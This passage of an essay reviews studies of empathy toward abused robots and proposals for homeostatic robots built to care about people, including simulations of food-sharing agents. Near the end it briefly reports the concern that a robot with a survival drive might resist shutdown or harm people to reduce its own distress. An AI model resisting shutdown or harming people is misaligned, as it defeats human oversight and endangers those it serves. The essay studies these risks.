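| Brief angry expressions per viewer | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Viewers reported clearly more anger on behalf of the two-legged robot and the humanoid than on behalf of the spider robot. For guilt, only the difference between the two-legged robot and the spider robot was reliable, although the paper's summary says the humanoid also produced significantly more guilt. The two-legged robot and the humanoid didn't differ reliably in how human they seemed, so the study in effect compared one mechanical-looking robot with two that seemed more human.

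The videos also differed in what people did to the robots. The spider had legs torn off, which is more destructive than being pushed over, but it didn't cause the most anger. Some viewers thought its owner was testing whether it could walk with fewer legs. In the other videos, people laughed as they kicked the robots, which looks like bullying. Viewers may have been angry at the mockery rather than moved by a more human body. Filming the same person kicking and laughing at all three robots would separate the two explanations.

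Yang and colleagues conclude that the uncanny valley doesn't weaken people's urge to protect a robot, because the two-legged robot seemed the eeriest and produced the most angry expressions. The evidence is weak. The difference in eeriness between the two-legged robot and the humanoid could be due to chance, and none of the robots looked nearly human. The facial result is based on only about 28 expressions among all the viewers of the two-legged robot, and a few expressive people could have produced most of them.

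In an experiment by Złotowski and colleagues, people perceived an almost human-looking android as less empathetic than a more machine-like robot, according to *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*. This result is about the empathy people saw in the robots, not the empathy they felt for them, so it doesn't show whether the most human-looking robots are an exception to the resemblance account.

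Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, report more of the viewers' comments. This paper evidently describes the same 201 people, with the same average age and average anger, so it isn't a replication. It identifies the third robot as a Unitree G1, which is a humanoid. The 2025 paper also calls this robot humanoid in its methods, but calls it "animal-like" and four-legged when it discusses the comments, so its claim that viewers were responding to an animal-like body is unreliable.

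Viewers in the 2026 paper's study were also asked how they would have reacted if the victim had been an animal. Those who had watched the spider robot mostly distinguished sharply between the two, because an animal is alive and feels pain. Some who had watched one of the two more humanlike robots compared it to a mistreated pet or a bullied child, and a few wanted robots to have the same protection from mistreatment as animals. Among viewers of these two robots who gave relatively more weight to loyalty, authority and purity than to preventing harm and unfairness, about 40% favoured some form of legal protection for robots.

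In a larger survey, *Are They Really Trying to Save Their Buddy?* (Sueur, Forin-Wiart and Pelé, 2020), 2,160 French respondents watched an engineer kick a four-legged, dog-like robot to demonstrate its balance. About 30% felt nothing. Sadness made up 36% of the feelings people named and anger 23%, but some people named more than one. That works out at about 30% of all respondents feeling sad and 19% feeling angry.

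These figures are probably too high for the general public. Three quarters of the respondents had pets, and more than a quarter belonged to an animal protection association. Just before seeing the robot, everyone had watched films of a sparrow, a macaque and an elephant apparently trying to help an unconscious companion, which may have put them in a sympathetic mood. Since nobody watched a real dog being kicked, the survey can't show how much less people felt for the robot than for a real dog.

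### Which features earn an AI concern

The robots in these studies differed in many ways at once. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) separated the effects of individual features with a conjoint experiment. In each of 13 tasks, 1,163 people in the United States read descriptions of two artificial beings and chose which one it would be more wrong to harm. The features varied randomly and independently, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed a being's chance of being chosen.

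| Feature | Rise in chance of being chosen, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Robot-like body | 6.6 |

The figures for the two body types are relative to having no body, and the others compare having a feature "to a great extent" with not having it at all. A human-like body added 9.3 points more than a robot-like one, which supports the resemblance account. The experiment didn't include an animal-like body, so it can't show whether a robot puppy would score higher than a humanoid that behaves the same way.

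Behaviour mattered at least as much as appearance. Expressing emotions may work partly as a visible sign of feeling, but a photograph couldn't show an AI acting on moral judgments. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and feel concern for it only if it seems to mean well. People's responses to animals are partly similar, since raters in 2019 were least willing to save the tick. But people don't expect animals to make moral judgments in order to deserve protection, and they admire tigers even though tigers sometimes kill people.

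As in the 2019 survey, participants had to choose even if they thought neither being could be wronged, so a large effect doesn't mean that people care much about any AI. All participants in the Ladak and Yang experiments came from Prolific, an online research platform. Sentience Institute's *aims survey 2024* describes most of its samples as convenience samples, made up of whoever is easy to recruit, so the exact figures may not hold for Americans in general.

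### Feeling for a robot without believing that it feels

A person can be upset by a video of a robot and still be sure that the robot feels nothing. One viewer of the spider video wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it." In the French survey, 46% of those who felt something when the engineer kicked the robot were certain that their reaction was justified, compared with 85% of those who felt nothing.

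Malinowska (2021), in *Can I Feel Your Pain?*, argues that the word "empathy" still applies when a robot has no feelings to understand or share, because the observer's state matches the one the robot's behaviour expresses. Psychologists often study empathy with photographs of actors pretending to be in pain, and Malinowska points out that rejecting empathy for robots would cast doubt on that research too.

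The comparison with actors shows that a display of pain is enough to set off an empathic response, but not that observers learn anything true about the robot from that response. An actor can at least feel pain on other occasions, and the photograph represents a state that people really have. It seems clearer to say that people respond to robots with some of the processes they use in empathy. This fits brain research cited by Yang and colleagues, in which watching people abuse robots produced activity similar to, but weaker than, the response to watching violence against humans.

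Empathy for robots can affect how people treat them. According to *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, people hesitated longer before hitting a bug-shaped robot with a hammer if they had read a story about its preferences and experiences. The robot's body was the same in both cases, so its appearance can't explain the difference. Soldiers have also called damaged bomb-disposal robots "injured" and said that destroyed ones "died", although these machines look nothing like people. Working alongside a robot may create attachment much as living with a pet does.

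Such feelings don't always stop people from harming a robot. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* describes a repetition of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving a learner increasingly strong electric shocks. When the learner was a robot, every participant went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with about two thirds in Milgram's best-known version, which had a human learner. Most participants presumably knew that electricity couldn't hurt the robot, so continuing doesn't necessarily show that they were callous.

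The most important difference between robots and animals is that people can design a robot's appearance separately from everything else about it. A chimpanzee inherited its expressive face together with a nervous system much like ours, so its resemblance to humans is some evidence that it feels. A manufacturer can give a robot a face without adding anything that could feel. Malinowska describes robots that signal pain when trainee dentists drill badly. A robot programmed to whimper will do so whether or not it has feelings, so by Bayes' theorem even a distressing whimper should not change a person's belief about whether the robot feels.

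Ladak, Harris and Anthis discuss a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that designers should make AI systems evoke reactions that fit their true moral status. Otherwise, people could waste money and effort protecting a charming machine that feels nothing, or disregard an unappealing one that does feel. People in Ladak and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT about as capable of feeling as a rock. They may have been right, but they would probably rate a sentient program with no face or voice much the same. The proposal is hard to follow because designers would first have to know which systems can feel, and they can't learn that from a system's appearance.

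## Whether robots built to feel would care about humans

Some researchers want to build robots with something like feelings of their own, partly in the hope that they would care about people. The decline of human empathy with evolutionary distance is a reason to doubt that they would. If people feel less for a trout than for an ape because the trout is less like them, a robot with feelings might care just as little about humans, who are unlike it.

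### A machine with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) point out that machines usually pursue goals that others give them. Living things have their own goal of staying alive, which they pursue through homeostasis, the regulation of energy, temperature and other body states within limits compatible with life. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mind's expression of how well this regulation is going, and they suggest that a machine with a similar process might come to care about what it does.

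Such a machine needs a body that can be harmed and sensors that detect the harm. Nerdist, which quotes the paper at length, describes one suitable material, a soft electronic skin containing droplets of liquid metal. When the skin ruptures, its electrical conductivity changes. Designers also choose internal variables, such as charge and temperature, and make the machine keep them within a safe range. The machine can then evaluate events by whether they push those variables toward or away from failure. Man and Damasio accept that the machine might only act as if it had feelings.

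None of this gives the machine a reason to care about anyone else. In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man, Damasio and others extended the proposal to empathy. They argued that a machine that only recognises emotions and performs sympathy resembles a sociopath, who can read people well and still not mind hurting them. In their view, the machine should also map other beings' states onto its own, so that their distress disturbs its balance. Damasio, quoted in Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, said it must "behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

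Parts of this design exist. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) compares a robot's low battery to hunger and its motor temperature to feeling too hot or too cold. It also describes a basic "feeling" robot that Lim and a colleague presented in 2015. The robot had physical states of this kind and an artificial version of the insula, a brain region that monitors the body, and it learned from people who praised, scolded and comforted it. Lim and Yalçin don't think that copying these functions is enough for real feeling. Few people believe that a robot vacuum cleaner feels hungry when it returns to its charger with a low battery.

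A team including Choong-Wan Woo and Karl Friston published a mathematical framework for self-regulating agents in August 2026. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes the team's virtual test world, where agents must manage food, water, body temperature and damage while avoiding predators. The researchers warn that regulating internal states is not evidence of consciousness. The tasks AlphaGalileo describes concern only the agent's own survival, so they can't show whether an agent would help anyone else.

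### Simulated agents that share food

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested whether self-regulating agents would help each other. The simplest of their three simulations imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and at each step it either eats or passes the food to a Partner that cannot get food on its own. Each agent's energy is either high or low. Without food, high energy drops to low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the simulation ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

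The Possessor learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its reward at each step is:

r = β(D₁ − D₂)

D is the agent's drive, a measure of how far it is from its preferred state. D₁ is the drive before the step, D₂ is the drive after it, and β is a positive constant. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so the Possessor gains by going from low to high. In some versions, Yoshida and Man coupled the two agents by adding half of the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

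D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

| Version | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive adds to the Possessor's | Possessor learns to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, but indiscriminately |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, more often when the Partner needs food |

Observing the Partner's need made no difference without the coupling. Knowing that another being suffers can also make no difference to people, such as the Dutch pest controllers' clients who agreed that rats feel pain but never considered their welfare.

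The coupling result follows almost directly from the equation. Yoshida and Man made the Partner's hunger unpleasant for the Possessor, and the Possessor learned to relieve it. When the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing the food cuts the Partner's drive by about 2.9, and half of that, about 1.5, counts for the Possessor. Passing also carries a 0.1 chance that the Possessor's own drive rises by 2.9, or about 0.3 on average. The Possessor therefore benefits from passing, and looking one step ahead it would benefit at any coupling weight above 0.1, while at a weight of zero passing brings it only risk.

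Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, hope that care can arise with less help from designers. They expect that an agent that can die will seek empowerment, meaning influence over a wide range of possible futures, which it would lose by dying. Other agents can widen or narrow that range, so an agent that plans far ahead may find it worthwhile to protect them. It may even come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

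They cite simulations with coupled agents as support, but in Yoshida and Man's simulations self-regulation alone never led to helping. These simulations may not be a fair test of the theory. They ended for both agents when the Partner starved, but an agent already in its preferred state got no reward for continuing, so the Possessor had no reason to prolong its life. If each step of survival were rewarded, the Possessor would probably learn to feed the Partner, but only because it needed the Partner alive. It would presumably stop once it no longer did.

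Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe a simulated agent that gave up some of its freedom of action so that a "pet" could move more, although the agent had no explicit goal of helping. The agent did this when its representation of the world included the pet's states, so the designers still influenced whom it helped.

In the first simulations, the program either gave the Possessor the Partner's energy level or added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's. A robot would have to infer a person's state from outward signs. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, therefore gave each agent a crude facial expression, a set of five numbers generated from its internal state. The Possessor learned which expressions went with which of its own states, then used what it had learned to infer the Partner's state from the Partner's expression. This worked because both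 agents generated expressions by exactly the same rule, an assumption that Yoshida and Man justify by the similarity of animals within a species.

In a simulation where the Possessor had to carry food to the Partner, coupled pairs survived for an average of about 2,600 to 2,800 steps if the Possessor observed the Partner's expressions and had learned to read them, and about 1,100 to 1,200 if it had not learned to read them. Uncoupled pairs lasted at most about 370 steps, even when the Possessor could read the Partner well. The averages are imprecise, and Yoshida and Man did not expect untrained agents to help at all. Still, the Partner seems to have survived longer when the Possessor cared but understood it poorly than when the Possessor understood it well but did not care.

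### The argument from animals

A robot and a person do not produce expressions by the same rule. This suggests a pessimistic argument, given here as a reconstruction and not as any particular researcher's position:

1. Human empathy falls as other beings' bodies differ more from our own.
2. It falls because empathy maps others' states onto one's own body.
3. A feeling robot would use the same kind of mapping.
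4. A robot's body differs from ours more than any animal's does.
5. A feeling robot would therefore care little for humans.

The argument assumes, without justification, that care depends on empathy. In the 2019 survey, evolutionary distance was less closely related to raters' willingness to save a species than to their sense of understanding it. A robot might likewise find people hard to understand and still give great weight to keeping them safe. The simulations with untrained agents also count against the argument's assumption that poor understanding leads to little concern.

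### Whether human empathy needs a similar body

Empathy declines with evolutionary distance on average, but a difference in bodies doesn't always reduce concern. Batson found that women felt more compassion for an injured dog than for an injured student. In *Understanding Empathy Toward Dissimilar Others in Challenging Everyday Interactions* (Watanabe and Kuruma, 2025), people without disabilities watched films of stroke patients, paralysed on one side, grasping a bottle or another person's hand. Viewers reported stronger negative empathic feelings when the patient used the paralysed hand, probably because the difficulty was visible.

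Dogs and stroke patients are both close to the viewer on a scale that runs from apes to oaks, so these cases don't refute the general decline in empathy with evolutionary distance. But they suggest that need can outweigh a moderate difference in bodies. Whether it could outweigh the difference between a person and a robot is unknown.

Empathy can also vary when bodies are alike. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes an experiment by Hein and colleagues in which part of the insula responded more to the pain of someone from the participant's own sports team than to that of a rival. In *Moderate similarity leads to empathic concern*, Salles, Fadel and Mograbi (2023) showed 87 people a clip about an athlete's life, then a video of the athlete in pain. Viewers showed more sadness if the life story was moderately or very similar to their own.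 If a robot's empathy worked like this, it might depend on whether the robot saw people as teammates, which may have little to do with anatomy.

Reasonable evidence supports the perception-action model, at least for pain. Lulla, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2024) write in *Empathy from dissimilarity* that empathizing with an experience often uses the same brain structures as having it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that reducing people's own pain through hypnosis also weakened their brains' responses to pain in others.

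But the observer doesn't seem to need a matching sensation or body part. Some people have a rare congenital condition that prevents them from feeling pain. According to *Walking a fine line*, Danziger and colleagues found that seeing someone else in pain still activated these people's brain regions involved in empathy. *Pain suffering and the self* reports that people born without a limb feel distress when they see that limb injured in someone else. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers gave 45 people a placebo gel that made their right hands less sensitive to pain. The participants reacted no less to pictures of injured right hands than to those of injured left hands.

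People who can't feel pain may compensate by reasoning. They also used frontal brain regions that may help with taking another's perspective, and they still feel other kinds of distress, such as fear. So a being may still need some unpleasant states of its own to feel empathy, as Man and Damasio's proposal would suggest. If so, whether anything can go badly for a robot would matter more than its lack of human skin.

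Even if people map others onto themselves, other things may cause empathy to decline with evolutionary distance, such as how easily people can read an animal's face. A robot could be good at reading human faces without having a human face itself.

### Who decides what a robot responds to

Designers can set a robot's concern for people more directly than breeders could change a dog's. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an agent that imagines swapping places with another and uses its own experience to estimate how good that would be. The designers choose a number, called selfishness, that determines how much this estimate affects the agent's behaviour. At 1 the agent considers only its own reward, and near 0 it pursues almost only what it believes the other wants.

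A machine also doesn't need to use itself as a model to work out what others value. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes an agent that reconstructed another agent's values without being told them. The other agent earned almost as much reward as it did when the first agent knew its values. However, the first agent's goal was to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards, so its designers had again built in concern for the other agent.

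Designers would have less control if they let care develop through learning, as Christov-Moore and colleagues hope to do. In their theory, an agent extends its sense of self to others that are reliable, coordinate well with it and share its future. Another robot of the same model would probably meet these conditions better than a person, because it would be more predictable and would depend on the same chargers and spare parts. Care that developed this way could favour robots over humans. This is a better reason to worry than the animal evidence, because it follows from how the machine is supposed to work.

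Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that robots will depend on people too, and that cooperation usually makes more futures possible than conflict does. This is plausible while people run the power stations and repair shops, but the argument is less reassuring for a robot that no longer needs people.

Coupling a robot's distress to a person's could also backfire. In the simulations, the Possessor could relieve the Partner's distress only by feeding it, but a real robot might leave the room or switch off its camera, much as people turn away from suffering that upsets them. Lim and Yalçin raise the worse possibility that a robot trying to reduce its own pain might eliminate its sources, including people. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that a robot with a drive to survive might resist being shut down, though they think a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

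### Different bodies with similar troubles

Whether a robot differs from us more than any animal does depends on which traits one compares. A humanoid robot is more like us than a trout is in having hands and an upright posture, but the trout is more like us in having cells and a nervous system. Neither comparison shows whether the robot could relate a person's troubles to its own.

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) offers a more useful kind of likeness. In its example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand another person's pleasure in liquorice by imagining that it is chocolate. The paper's artificial agent does this in simple video games. If it seeks pellets of one colour and another agent seeks a different colour, it learns to picture the other's pellets in its own colour. It tries to change the scene as little as possible while making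 the other agent's choices look like ones it would make itself.

Senadeera and colleagues define the degree of analogy between two agents as the share of features for which such a substitution works. The measure doesn't depend on anatomy, so in principle a robot could have a high degree of analogy with a person. But the agents in these games could all perceive the same kinds of situation and take the same kinds of action, which isn't true of robots and people.

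Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest an even more abstract likeness. People and robots can both run out of energy, suffer damage and stop working for good, and the researchers hope this shared predicament will help each understand the other. A robot with a backup copy would only partly share that predicament, because its owner could restore it after its body was destroyed.

The decline in human empathy with evolutionary distance weakens the hope that a vulnerable robot would automatically care about people, though it doesn't show that the robot would not. Vulnerability may be necessary for caring about others, but humans are vulnerable and most of them feel little for a tick. All 52 species in the 2019 survey can be injured and die, yet raters were far more willing to save some than others.

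### A robot meets two people in trouble

Suppose a robot monitors only its battery charge and motor temperature. Its battery is half empty, and its motors are at their normal 40 °C. It finds one person who has fallen and can't get up, and another whose body temperature has dropped from 37 °C to 33 °C.

If the robot compares these people's conditions directly with its own sensor readings, it will misunderstand both. A motor is safe at 33 °C, so the freezing person seems fine to the robot. A robot that often overheats might even open a window. The robot doesn't react to the fallen person, because a fall involves neither a loss of charge nor a rise in motor heat. *Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) likewise criticises the Golden Rule for assuming that others want to be treated as we do.

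The robot would do better to compare how close each body is to failing:

d = |x − n| / |f − n|

Here x is the current value, n is the normal value and f is the value at which the body fails. If the body fails at 27 °C, an illustrative figure, the freezing person has gone 4 of the 10 degrees toward failure, so d is 0.4. The robot would have the same d with its battery at 60%. The fallen person can't move around, like a robot with a flat battery, so d is 1. The robot's own battery is half empty, so its d is 0.5.

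In some of their simulations, Yoshida and Man used the square of an agent's deviation as its drive. If the robot does the same and gives other people's drives a weight of w, its total drive is:

D = 0.5² + w(0.4² + 1²)

| Source of the robot's drive | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own battery | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The freezing person | 0 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| The fallen person | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

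If the robot deals with the largest problem first, a weight of 0.5 makes it help the fallen person, then recharge, then fetch a blanket for the freezing one. At a weight of 2, it helps both people before recharging. At zero, it helps neither, even if it reads their condition accurately. The weight changes what the robot does even though its body is equally unlike theirs in all three cases.

The result also depends on what counts as failure. The designers might set the limit at 32 °C, because cold can leave a person too confused to find shelter long before it kills them. The freezing person's d would then be 0.8, and at a weight of 0.5 their share of the drive would rise from 0.08 to 0.32, above the battery's share.

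The comparison with a flat battery may give the robot a reason to act, but not enough information to know what to do. A person who has fallen needs help getting up, unless they have a broken hip, in which case they need an ambulance and shouldn't be pulled. To help, the robot would also have to learn facts about people that it could never discover by monitoring itself.

### Why no estimate of robot care follows

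The pessimistic argument is right that a vulnerable body would not by itself make a robot care about people, and that a robot using itself as a model would probably understand other robots better than it understood humans. But it doesn't follow that the robot would care little for humans. A robot that misreads people could overestimate their distress as easily as underestimate it, and its designers could make it give that distress a large weight.

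The evidence on the empathy gradient also comes only from humans, and a robot would share none of their evolutionary history. Any learner that uses itself as a model for others should arguably make more mistakes about beings less like itself. This is a good reason to test how well robots understand people, but it doesn't help predict how much they would care about them.

The animal data cannot be used to estimate how much a robot would care about humans, because a robot has no evolutionary divergence time from humans. In the example, the robot's priorities changed with the weight and the failure point, which its designers would have to choose.

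Researchers could measure a gradient in simulated agents by making the Partner's expressions progressively less like the Possessor's and recording how much food the Partner receives at each coupling weight. This would show whether dissimilarity reduces helping when the motivation to help stays the same. The result would apply only to those agents, since a different design could have a different slope or none.
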